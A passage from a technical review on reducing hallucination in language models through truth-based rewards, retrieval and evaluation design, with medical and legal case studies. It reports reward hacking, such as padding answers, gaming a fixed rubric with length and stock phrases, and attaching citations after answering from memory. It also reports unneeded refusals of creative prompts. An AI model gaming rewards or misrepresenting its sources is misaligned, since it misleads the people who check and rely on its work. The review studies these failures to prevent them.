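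On PopQA, the model gave about 2 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. On GPQA, it gave about 5 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. Its scores did not fall when it was required to answer every question, so it had kept the knowledge and was abstaining on some questions it could have answered. This is the clearest evidence so far that training can greatly reduce hallucination without causing forgetting.

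The model is unreliable on obscure facts. On PopQA, only 40% of the answers it still attempts are correct. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score about −9 per 100 questions, while a model that never answers would score 0.

#### Is the yes-or-no score what matters?

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested rewards that each changed one part of the design. Converting VeriScore to a pass or fail at 50% still damaged answer quality, so a yes-or-no score is not enough by itself. When the reward penalised the share of claims that were contradicted, the model added true but less relevant statements. When the same verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the model imitated styles that the verifier rated highly. The reward that worked gave a single verdict on the whole answer.

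Luo and colleagues reran both rewards as baselines for their own method and got much weaker results on Qwen models. Their score combines the share of supported claims with coverage, which is the number of supported claims relative to a target.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
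| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The different measure can't explain all of this. If the all-or-nothing reward had removed three quarters of the false claims in biographies and kept nearly all the true ones, as in the original study, the combined score on the biography test should have risen sharply, but for Qwen3-8B it rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. Luo and colleagues had less reason to tune a rival method carefully, and their training questions may have differed. Still, the size of the original effect may depend a good deal on the training set-up.

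### Baichuan-M3's conditional penalty

Unlike the studies above, which used general models, *Baichuan-M3* describes a medical model with 235 billion weights and a different way to address reward hacking. Medical answers often contain dozens of claims, so an all-or-nothing reward can be harsh. Before the team added a truth penalty, the verifier refuted 4.68% of the model's claims. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 15% of answers with 40 claims would have none refuted.

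The simplest graded alternative adds a penalty to the task score:

reward = task score − α · (hallucinated claims / all claims)

The task score measures, from 0 to 1, how well an answer meets a rubric. A model can exploit this formula by padding its answers, or by becoming so cautious that it leaves out useful medical information. The team changed the penalty in three ways.

#### Grouping and weighting claims

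First, software turns each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups claims with similar numbers. Only one claim from each group counts, so the model gains nothing by repeating a fact in different words.

Second, each remaining claim gets a weight w, which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The team intend this "saliency weight" to make errors in the main message count for more than errors in passing remarks. The penalty is

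R_fact = −(sum of w over refuted or uncertain claims) / (sum of w over all claims)

In an example with four claims weighted 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, one claim is false. If the false claim has a weight of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/2.5 = 0.36. If it has a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 0.12. Without weights, the penalty would be 0.25 in both cases.

Similarity to a sentence is a rough stand-in for medical importance. A trivial claim that fills a whole sentence, such as "Paracetamol is a medicine", would probably get a weight near 1, while a dose in the middle of a long sentence could get less. Grouping stops repetition, but a model could still dilute its errors with different trivial facts, each in its own sentence.

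To save time, the verifier reuses earlier verdicts on claims with similar meanings, and the team acknowledge that it may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. For example, it might apply a verdict on "15 mg per kilogram" to "50 mg per kilogram". The team rely on the grouping and weighting to limit the effect of such errors, but the grouping also depends on similarity of meaning, so it could well put two different doses in the same group.

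#### The gate

Third, the penalty applies in full only to answers that already do well on the task:

reward = task score + gate · R_fact

gate = σ( 10 · (task score − 0.85) / 0.2 )

σ is the sigmoid function from the DPO loss. The gate is about 0.007 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. It is meant to let the model learn medicine first and to penalise false claims once the model is competent. But the gate applies to each answer separately, so even late in training a poor answer full of false claims loses almost no reward for them. Its reward is low only because its task score is low.

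The formula has a side effect that the team do not discuss. Write r for the task score and f for the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. The reward is r − gate(r) · f, and its slope as r rises is

1 − 50 · gate · (1 − gate) · f

At the midpoint the gate is 0.5, so the slope is 1 − 12.5 · f, which is negative when f is above 8%. If more than 8% of an answer's content is false or uncertain, a slightly better task score therefore lowers the total reward.

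| Task score | Reward if f = 5% | Reward if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The formula sometimes rewards a worse answer. An answer that is one-fifth false earns more at a task score of 0.80 than at 0.90. Such cases were probably common early on, because 8.3% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain before the team introduced the penalty. The model can also reduce the penalty as intended, by making fewer false claims. Halving the false share at a task score of 0.90 would raise the reward to 0.81.

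#### Results

In practice the loss of quality was small. The table shows HealthBench scores and the shares of claims that the team's verifier refuted or could not settle.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted (% of claims) | Uncertain (% of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the truth penalty | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 |

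The penalty nearly halved both kinds of doubtful claim and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. The comparison does not include the number of claims per answer, so some of the reduction may come from the model making fewer claims. But HealthBench gives credit for covering the important points, so the model can't have left out much that mattered.

A separate experiment that started from an earlier version of the model supports the need for the gate and the weights. With no truth penalty, the task score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8% of claims. The simple penalty reduced hallucination but severely reduced medical reasoning performance. With all three changes, the hallucination rate fell to about 3.5% and the task score stayed near 0.665. The experiment didn't test the gate separately from the other changes, so it can't show which change contributed most.

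The medical model Baichuan-M3 ranks above GPT-5.2-High, an older general model, only if an uncertain claim is given more than about 11% of the weight of a refuted one. Baichuan-M3's training penalised uncertain claims as if they were fully false, so it is not surprising that the model does relatively well on them. None of these results measures ability outside medicine.

The team also used separate probes to measure the knowledge in the model's weights, then compared the model's claims with it. Among claims that the verifier supported, 88.3% agreed with that knowledge. Among refuted claims, the share that agreed rose to 44.9% with the truth penalty. The team call these matching false claims "honest errors", meaning that the model repeats something false it has learned rather than contradicting something true it knows. They conclude that most of the remaining hallucinations are honest errors,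 but 44.9% is less than half. A safer conclusion is that training mainly removed errors in which the model contradicted its own knowledge. This agrees with the forced-answer results for Qwen3, where the reward changed what the model would state but not what it knew. A hospital that wants its model to learn new doses will need another method.

#### Moving the target

Models can also hack task scores. Because its rubric was fixed, Baichuan-M2 learned to write at length and use defensive stock phrases, as well as add risky details. For Baichuan-M3, another model searches high-scoring answers for hidden faults and drafts new rubric items to catch them. Human experts review the drafts. An item is added to the rubric only if Baichuan-M3 often violates it, and is removed once the model stops violating it.

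### A gate in the opposite direction

Baichuan-M3 penalises false statements only when the answer is good. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) reverse this in *MedAgent-R1*, giving credit for a correct answer only when its supporting claims hold up. Their model, built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, searches medical sources, lists claims with citations and then answers an exam question.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers is risky. In one experiment, this raised average accuracy on four medical tests from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. Such a model might recommend the right heart drug but claim that the drug prevents 38% of events, when the cited trial found 14%.

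The gate gives an answer credit for accuracy only if every claim has a minimum level of support from its own citation. The share of badly supported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, so the requirement did not reduce accuracy on these tests. Two smaller reward terms discourage other shortcuts. One rewards searches that return relevant text, and the other penalises each search, because a model that cites enough passages will eventually find one that seems to fit.

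A gate this strict works only if the model can already pass it some of the time. Chen, Zhang and Cai first trained their model with supervised fine-tuning on answers filtered for correctness and support. Without that step, most answers might have received no reward, leaving the model little to learn from. The gate also rejects true claims that have the wrong citation, because it counts them as badly supported.

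*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies an all-or-nothing rule to answers based on documents. One model writes an answer, turns its claims into questions, and then answers those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. Any mismatch brings a penalty of −1 for the whole answer. The check is blind because a checker that has already read a plausible error tends to accept it. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, including one version on biomedical questions, and concentrated on numbers. That focus would suit a hospital worried about doses, but an answer with no numbers to check would escape the penalty.

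### Rewarding coverage

Other developers deal with empty answers by including coverage in the reward itself. *G-CARL* (2026), a method for explaining medical reports to patients, uses the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

reward = 2 · precision · coverage / (precision + coverage)

If the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, an answer that makes one true claim where five are needed has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.2, and scores 0.33. An answer with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.8 scores 0.85. A short, safe answer is no longer the best choice, but someone has to decide what a complete answer contains so that coverage can be measured.

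*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes preparing a checklist of facts for each question in advance. Because the checking needs no web searches during training, it took 57 seconds in a test, compared with 198 for a FActScore reward and 235 for VeriScore. Preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours, but developers can reuse them. A hospital's pharmacists could write such checklists for common drugs, including the dose per kilogram, the minimum interval between doses and the daily maximum. An answer that omitted the maximum would then lose marks even if everything in it were true.

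## Answering from retrieved documents

Rewarding a model for truthful answers changes which facts it will state but doesn't teach it new doses. Training it on new doses can damage its knowledge of old ones. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), avoids both problems by giving the model the relevant page with each question.

### How retrieval works

The hospital would first build an index by using software to cut the drug reference into short passages and turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering*, Rakin, Shibly and colleagues (2024) cut the source material for a hotel question-answering system into 50,139 passages of about 100 to 120 words.

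When a nurse asks about paracetamol for a child of 18 kg, the software computes an embedding q for the question and compares it with the embedding d of every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| · |d|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems search by keyword instead, or combine both methods. The software puts the question and the highest-scoring passages in the prompt. The model then writes "270 mg" and cites the passage that gives 15 mg per kilogram.

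Splitting documents into passages can also separate facts that belong together. If a drug's dose is at the end of one passage and its daily maximum is at the start of the next, the search may return only the dose.

### Does retrieval cost any ability?

Retrieval can reduce the general ability of the system doctors use, because the added text affects the model's answers. This can happen even though retrieval involves no training, so the model forgets nothing. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, cites experiments in which documents that only seemed relevant made general question answering worse. The hospital's model might know a dose and still get it wrong because the search returned a page about a drug with a similar name.

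Limiting a model to certain documents can also stop it from using its own knowledge. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, and found that it gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test with 200 legal research questions, Midpage (a legal product) and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents. ChatGPT in particular would then answer from its own knowledge, which earned it some partial credit. Such an answer may be useful to a lawyer who will check it, but relying on one for a drug dose is risky.

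Unlike losses from forgetting, these losses disappear when the hospital turns the search off. The hospital should still run its general tests with the search on, because tests without it would show no loss, however much the documents distracted the model.

### Where an answer can go wrong

#### The search finds the wrong document

Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. They also asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. It probably retrieved this case because the text repeats the word "judge" and has a plaintiff called William Luther, which made the case's embedding similar to the question's.

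A model could still avoid an error by recognising that none of the retrieved documents fits. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cited a case, and the model had to pick the holding (the legal point a court decided) that the case was cited for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Six general language models wrongly picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

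Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the altered items, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the general models. But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of items where the right holding was present, while every general model did so in fewer than 8%. For 1,000 questions in the same proportions, Jev would make about 24 fewer wrong picks on the altered items, but a lawyer would have to look up at least 125 more answers that were already among the options. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong citation would do.

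#### The model misreads the right document

In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise users' intellectual property in an online game. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrongly attributed the announcement to the court. The tool already had the right passage, so more documents wouldn't have prevented the error.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) describes summaries that reported a HINTS examination, an eye-movement test used for dizziness, as positive when it was negative. GPT-4, an older general model, summarised 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies like this one, and 42% contained information that was not in the notes. The reviewers' list of errors includes 15 cases in which a model filled in redacted words, so the 42% may overstate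 the problem for a hospital using its own complete notes.

#### Memory overrides the document

When asked about abortion law, Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" standard applied, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title. A plausible explanation is that the old rule appeared so often in the model's training data that it outweighed the articles. Magesh and colleagues raise this as a general possibility, but they couldn't see exactly which text the tool had passed to the model, so the model may instead have misinterpreted the articles.

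A developer with full access could test whether a model uses its retrieved documents by asking the same question without them, and then with versions altered to state a different rule. If the answer never changes, the model is ignoring the documents. MedAgent-R1 learned to do something similar when its developers rewarded only correct answers.

#### The citation is real but does not support the claim

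Lexis+ AI described the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. A link to *Lopez* would work, so checking that the case exists would not catch the error. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 933 included the same kind of error, a real authority cited for something it does not support.

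Software often misses the subtler errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* reports that models detected 93% to 100% of citations where the researchers had substituted an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, the models detected 37% to 61% in court opinions. GPT-4o had the highest detection rate but also rejected 35% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest and rejected only 4%. Telling the models to check the cited page helped, but it also increased false alarms.

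### The 2024 study of legal research tools

The often-quoted hallucination rate of 17% to 33% for legal research tools comes from a study by Magesh and colleagues. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions covered general legal research, rules that vary by court or date, and simple facts about cases, and some were built on a false premise.

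An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations, counted as incomplete. People with legal training graded every answer, and another grader agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

| Tool | Accurate (% of questions) | Incomplete (% of questions) | Hallucinated (% of questions) | Hallucinated (% of accurate and hallucinated answers) |
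|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | about 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | about 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20 | 62 | about 17 | about 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI when incomplete answers were excluded, although the two had similar rates across all answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each Westlaw answer had more room for at least one error. GPT-4, answering without documents, hallucinated more than any of the tools, but its prompt told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it abstain less often.

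Magesh and colleagues also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. An answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause (% of hallucinated answers) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source that did not apply, such as an overruled case | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool more often made errors after finding useful material. A developer could not tell from a single hallucination rate which part of a system to repair.

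### Newer tests of legal tools

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study behind these rates outdated and says current tools are much better. It also describes how vendors retreated from their promises. LexisNexis, for instance, changed the title of a blog post from "hallucination-free" citations to "trustworthy" ones.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), a group that includes one of the original researchers, have since tested newer products from the same two vendors on a different task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, they asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states and took the reference answers from a survey by government lawyers. Several members of the group had helped to develop STARA, a research tool.

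| System | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers that were right (%) | True "yes" cases found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| Standard retrieval | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |

Westlaw's tool found most of the laws but also reported many that didn't exist, often because it misread a related provision. It accepted only 300 characters of input, so it received shortened instructions. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws. When Afane and colleagues repeated 24 of the Lexis+ AI questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

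STARA's score rises to 92% after corrections for laws that the government lawyers had missed. The researchers corrected the answers only for their own tool, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with the others. Lexis+ AI's similar scores in the two studies (65% and 64%) are a coincidence, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, whereas the 2024 questions needed a written answer with sources.

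Vals AI's test is closer to ordinary legal research. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers from July 2025 without knowing which product each came from. Three legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. The legal products scored 6 points higher on average for the quality of their sources. An answer can lose accuracy marks for reasons other than hallucination, so these scores don't give a hallucination rate. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were absent, as Legal IT Insider notes in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

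These studies can't show how far hallucination has fallen since 2024, because none repeats the original questions on the original products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in legal AI research, where evaluations are few and each measures a different task. Errors still reach the courts. In April 2026, a US appeals court found some in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

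### A summary tool in hospital records

The hospital might also want a model to summarise patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a tool that does this in a group of seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries and used on average only 5.8% of a patient's available notes.

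The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into "atomic content units", which are much like atomic claims. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with doctors' judgements on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about 7 of the 60 in an average summary.

The detector disagreed with the doctors on about 3% of units. Assuming the other summaries followed the same pattern, the true rate would be about 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm and about 15% if every one were a missed error. Five summaries are also too few to estimate the error rate reliably. Yesil Science calls the flagged units fabricated, but a flagged unit may be a misreading rather than an invention.

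A tool may need only a few notes to summarise a patient's record, because records contain a lot of repetition, but it will miss an allergy that appears only in a note it skipped. Technical limits may force a tool to skip notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool that read only certain types of note and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together.

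The summaries were also inconsistent. When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors might therefore learn different things about the same patient, even if both summaries are true. Nearly half the surveyed clinicians were comfortable relying on the tool with little checking, which seems too trusting if several claims in each summary are doubtful.

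### Retrieval or fine-tuning?

To compare the two methods fairly, the hospital would train one copy of a base model on the drug reference and let another copy search the same reference. It would ask both copies the same questions about doses and test their general ability.

*MedMeta* found that MedGemma had no clear advantage over Gemma when both had the relevant studies in the prompt. This doesn't show that retrieval would work better than specialised training in practice, because the researchers supplied the documents, so no search could fail. MedGemma was also trained on medicine broadly, not just on the studies in question.

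The near-matched pair in *MedHallu* gives little support for the idea that fine-tuning might still help by making a model better at reading medical documents. OpenBioLLM-70B was also much worse than its base model at detecting gaps in a patient's records, a skill that a retrieval system needs when its search fails.

Retrieval therefore looks like the better starting point for doses that change, especially as a pharmacist can check the page an answer came from. The hospital has more reason to fine-tune the model for a stable skill, such as replying in one line, than to fine-tune it on next year's dose table.

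### Training a model to use documents

Developers can also combine the two methods by training a model to answer from retrieved text. Rakin and colleagues fine-tuned several retrieval systems on their hotel data and reported better answers and significantly fewer hallucinations in all of them. In one system, they trained the search component together with the part that writes answers, recalculating the passages' embeddings during training. That system's gains could come from finding better passages as well as from using them more faithfully.

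MedAgent-R1 offers clearer evidence about faithfulness because its developers checked each claim against its citation. Their stricter reward made the citations far more reliable. However, they tested the model with a search tool available, so the results don't show how well it would answer without one.

A model that learns to follow its documents could also become worse at rejecting bad ones. General models already have this problem. *Mount Sinai Study* (Pennic, 2026) describes research in which nine models, given more than a million prompts, often repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. One note advised patients with bleeding to drink cold milk, and a summary that repeated this advice would be dangerous even though it matched the note.

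The hospital needs its model to accept a document that corrects an outdated dose and to question one that lists 150 mg per kilogram because somebody typed an extra zero. Rewarding agreement with the document would teach only the first. Training would also have to include wrong or irrelevant documents, with answers that point out the problem.

Demir's study suggests that a model can learn part of this. Qwen3-8B, a general model, was trained for about 90 minutes on 10,000 legal items, some of which had no correct option. It learned from Jev's probabilities instead of labelled answers, and came to choose or decline much as Jev does. But Jev still picks a wrong holding in 30% of cases where none is right, and the test items had the same format as the training items. The result is little evidence of whether the trained model could spot a false statement in an otherwise relevant document, or still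 answer a legal question without a document.

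## What counts as a trade-off and which evaluations can show one

After a training run, the hospital may find that its model invents fewer doses but has become worse at arithmetic. This is a trade-off only if the hospital has to choose between fewer invented doses and better arithmetic, and one run can't establish that. The run may have gone badly, or another method may reduce the invented doses just as much without harming the arithmetic.

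### The best achievable frontier

Suppose the hospital has one base model and a fixed budget for data and computing. Many training runs are possible within that budget, and each would produce a model m with a hallucination rate H(m) and an ability score A(m). For any hallucination rate h, define

F(h) = the highest A(m) of any achievable model with H(m) ≤ h

The curve F is the frontier. A stricter limit on hallucination leaves fewer models to choose from, so F either stays level or falls as h gets smaller. A trade-off exists where F falls, because the hospital can reduce hallucination only by accepting less ability. Where F is level, it can reduce hallucination without losing ability.

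The frontier can't be observed directly, because a trained model shows only that one combination of H and A is achievable, and a better one may exist. Finding a particular loss in many models therefore doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable, but a single model that avoids it is enough to show that it isn't.

A bad training run can make a model hallucinate more and also lose general ability. If the learning rate is too high, for instance, the model may forget both drug doses and multiplication. This is not a trade-off, because a lower learning rate would reduce both harms.

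A loss that a better method would avoid is harder to recognise, because one figure does improve while the other gets worse. A crude penalty might halve the number of invented doses but also make the model withhold useful answers. If a better penalty gives the same reduction without losing the useful answers, the first model was below the frontier. In Baichuan-M3, the gated and weighted penalty avoided most of the damage that the simple one did to medical reasoning.

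The definition also depends on what counts as ability. If A covers only tests outside medicine, a base model with a filter that refuses every question about drugs gets a perfect result, although it is useless for looking up doses. An evaluation therefore needs to measure at least false statements in the field, true statements in the field, and ability outside it.

### Three arguments that a cost is unavoidable

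#### Detail carries risk

The more claims an answer contains, the more of them can be false. Suppose an answer about paracetamol has four claims, with a 99%, 95%, 90% and 30% chance of being true. On average, 3.14 of them will be true and 0.86 false. Leaving out the least certain claim lowers the averages to 2.84 true and 0.16 false, so the model avoids 0.70 false claims but also loses 0.30 true ones.

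This argument holds for a model that already leaves out its least certain claims first and can't learn anything more. Most models are not that selective, so they can improve before this trade-off applies. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a general model trained to follow a setting for how factual its answer should be. Its training examples leave out as little as possible, starting with the details the model is least sure of. At the same level of accuracy, the trained model gave more informative answers than rival methods. With the setting at 1.0, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none of the rivals' answers.

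Becker and colleagues count true and false claims for several methods. They asked models for biographies and for descriptions of 500 subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography, and checked the claims against web pages. Recall Rewrite, described earlier, is their filter for claims the base model can't recall. An older method, UNIT-cut, removes claims the base model gives a low probability. All the models below started from Qwen3-4B, a general model, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

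| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals (of 500) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 8,059 | about 2,460 | 2 | 69.8 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | about 1,880 | 0 | 68.5 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | about 1,160 | 55 | 68.9 |
| Alibaba's own full training | 8,722 | about 1,430 | 85 | 80.7 |

On this test, UNIT-cut removed about 580 unsupported claims without reducing the number of supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed about 720 more but also removed nearly 2,000 supported ones, which looks like a trade-off between the two filters. Alibaba's version produced fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones than UNIT-cut, after training on far more data and in more stages. Because of that extra training, its result doesn't show what the small training set could have achieved, but it does show that the base model alone doesn't determine how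 much true information is lost by avoiding false claims.

The trade-off also varies between models. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that helpfulness stayed the same or improved in six of seven general models and fell slightly in Qwen3-8B, which had the largest reduction in hallucination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more broadly that original text and plausible falsehoods come from the same mechanisms, so reducing either also reduces the other. This treats going beyond the training data as much the same as being wrong. The sentence "A child of 18 kg needs 270 mg" may appear nowhere in the training data and still be true. An invented character in a short story isn't a hallucination, because nobody offers the story as fact.

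#### Abstaining gives up right answers

A model that abstains will decline some questions it would have answered correctly, unless it can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The evidence suggests that models are far from perfect at this. One of Becker and colleagues' tests mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, made by replacing nouns with invented concepts. Recall Rewrite raised the model's abstention rate on the unanswerable questions from 51% to 79%. Judging from the published figures, it also raised the rate on the answerable questions from about 24% to 47%.

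The number of correct answers a model loses by declining questions depends on how well it judges which ones it can answer. If a model can get 520 of 1,000 questions right when it has to answer them all, a model with the same knowledge and perfect judgement would answer those 520 and decline the other 480. Better judgement brings a model closer to that limit, and retrieval can raise the limit.

Refusals can also lower a general test score without any loss of skill. On IFEval, the Recall Rewrite model scored 3.2 points lower than the model trained with ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues found that it had refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On the remaining prompts, the two models scored about the same, at 56.3% and 56.5%. The refusals would still make the model less useful for creative writing, but the remedy would be to correct them rather than to retrain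 the model to follow instructions.

#### Weight updates interfere

All of a model's skills depend on the same weights, so training that corrects the drug doses it gives may also harm its arithmetic. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, fine-tuned six general models on the same 534,000 medical examples. Average general ability fell in four of the six, mostly because the models became worse at following instructions. Four models lost 17.6 to 31.4 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

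This shows that interference can be severe, but there is a trade-off only if every achievable set of weights with fewer false doses also has worse arithmetic. The same medical data did not lower the general average of the other two models. In the InstructReplay experiments described earlier, a KL penalty on general examples removed most of the loss while the models learned their new facts just as well. Further training can also improve other abilities. Harmon and colleagues found that training base models on worked reasoning greatly improved their mathematics and logic and caused little forgetting in most subjects, but more on questions about culture.

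Another possible remedy is merging, which combines the weights of the trained model with those of the original. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, merged each of their German medical models with its original to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They cite earlier studies in which merging restored general ability and kept the new knowledge. But Harmon and colleagues found that merging doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

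When learning new facts damages old ones, hallucination increases and general ability falls, so interference doesn't necessarily create a trade-off between reducing hallucination and preserving ability. A developer can also reduce hallucination without adding new facts, by teaching a model to decline questions it is uncertain about.

### A design that can show both effects

To find out whether it faces a trade-off, the hospital should test the same base model before and after training, under the same conditions. It should also train a control version through the same stages without the measure against hallucination, so it can tell whether that measure or the rest of the training caused a change.

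Drug questions need to be tested both with the model allowed to abstain and with it required to answer. For long answers, the hospital needs the numbers of true and false claims as well as the rate.

The tests should cover the model's own field, neighbouring subjects and distant ones. For a model that specialises in drugs, these could be doses, diagnosis, and arithmetic or coding, respectively. A hospital testing the model should keep the result for every question so that it can count how many individual answers got worse and how many got better.

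A study should also train models at several strengths of hallucination control, for example with different penalties, because a single trained model gives only one point on the trade-off curve. The length of training matters too. Doll and colleagues saved 18 versions of each of eight models during training on German medical text. A judge model's preference for the answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same share of its gain. This difference is based on only six models and is not quite statistically reliable (p = 0.06). Still, a developer who stopped training when the judge's preference levelled off could end up with a model that sounds medical but still lacks knowledge it would have gained from more training.

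Finally, the verifier and the tests must not be used to train the model or to decide when to stop training. A second verifier is also useful. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared seven science models with the general models they came from. Each model wrote short paragraphs about 2,500 scientific and scholarly concepts. When the researchers checked the claims against survey papers, five of the science models scored 2 to 7 points lower than their base models and two scored about the same.

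For one pair, however, the result depended on the verifier. OpenScholar, a science model designed for use with retrieval, scored lower than its base model when checked against survey papers (62.8 against 65.0) and higher when checked against web search results (62.9 against 60.4). Across 15,000 answers, the two verifiers' scores correlated at only 0.22. They use different scoring formulas as well as different evidence, so a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. In a sample of 958 claims, the web verifier agreed with human judgements 69% of the time and the survey verifier 61%. The human judges had seen the same web results, which probably favoured the web verifier, and they agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

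### The hospital's results

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital trains four models from one base model. It trains model A with a learning rate that is too high, and model B with a small learning rate and a strong penalty for false statements. It trains model C like B but adds general examples, and model D like C but with a weaker penalty. Each test of short questions has 1,000 items.

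| Invented results | Base | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug questions, may abstain: right | 500 | 470 | 425 | 430 | 495 |
| Drug questions, may abstain: wrong | 400 | 430 | 120 | 120 | 220 |
| Drug questions, may abstain: declined | 100 | 100 | 455 | 450 | 285 |
| Drug questions, must answer: right | 520 | 485 | 515 | 520 | 525 |
| Long drug answers: true claims per answer | 20 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 19.5 |
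| Long drug answers: false claims per answer | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Other medical questions: right | 600 | 560 | 540 | 590 | 597 |
| Arithmetic and instructions: right | 700 | 610 | 640 | 695 | 698 |
| Arithmetic and instructions: lost / gained | – | 150 / 60 | 110 / 50 | 80 / 75 | 76 / 74 |

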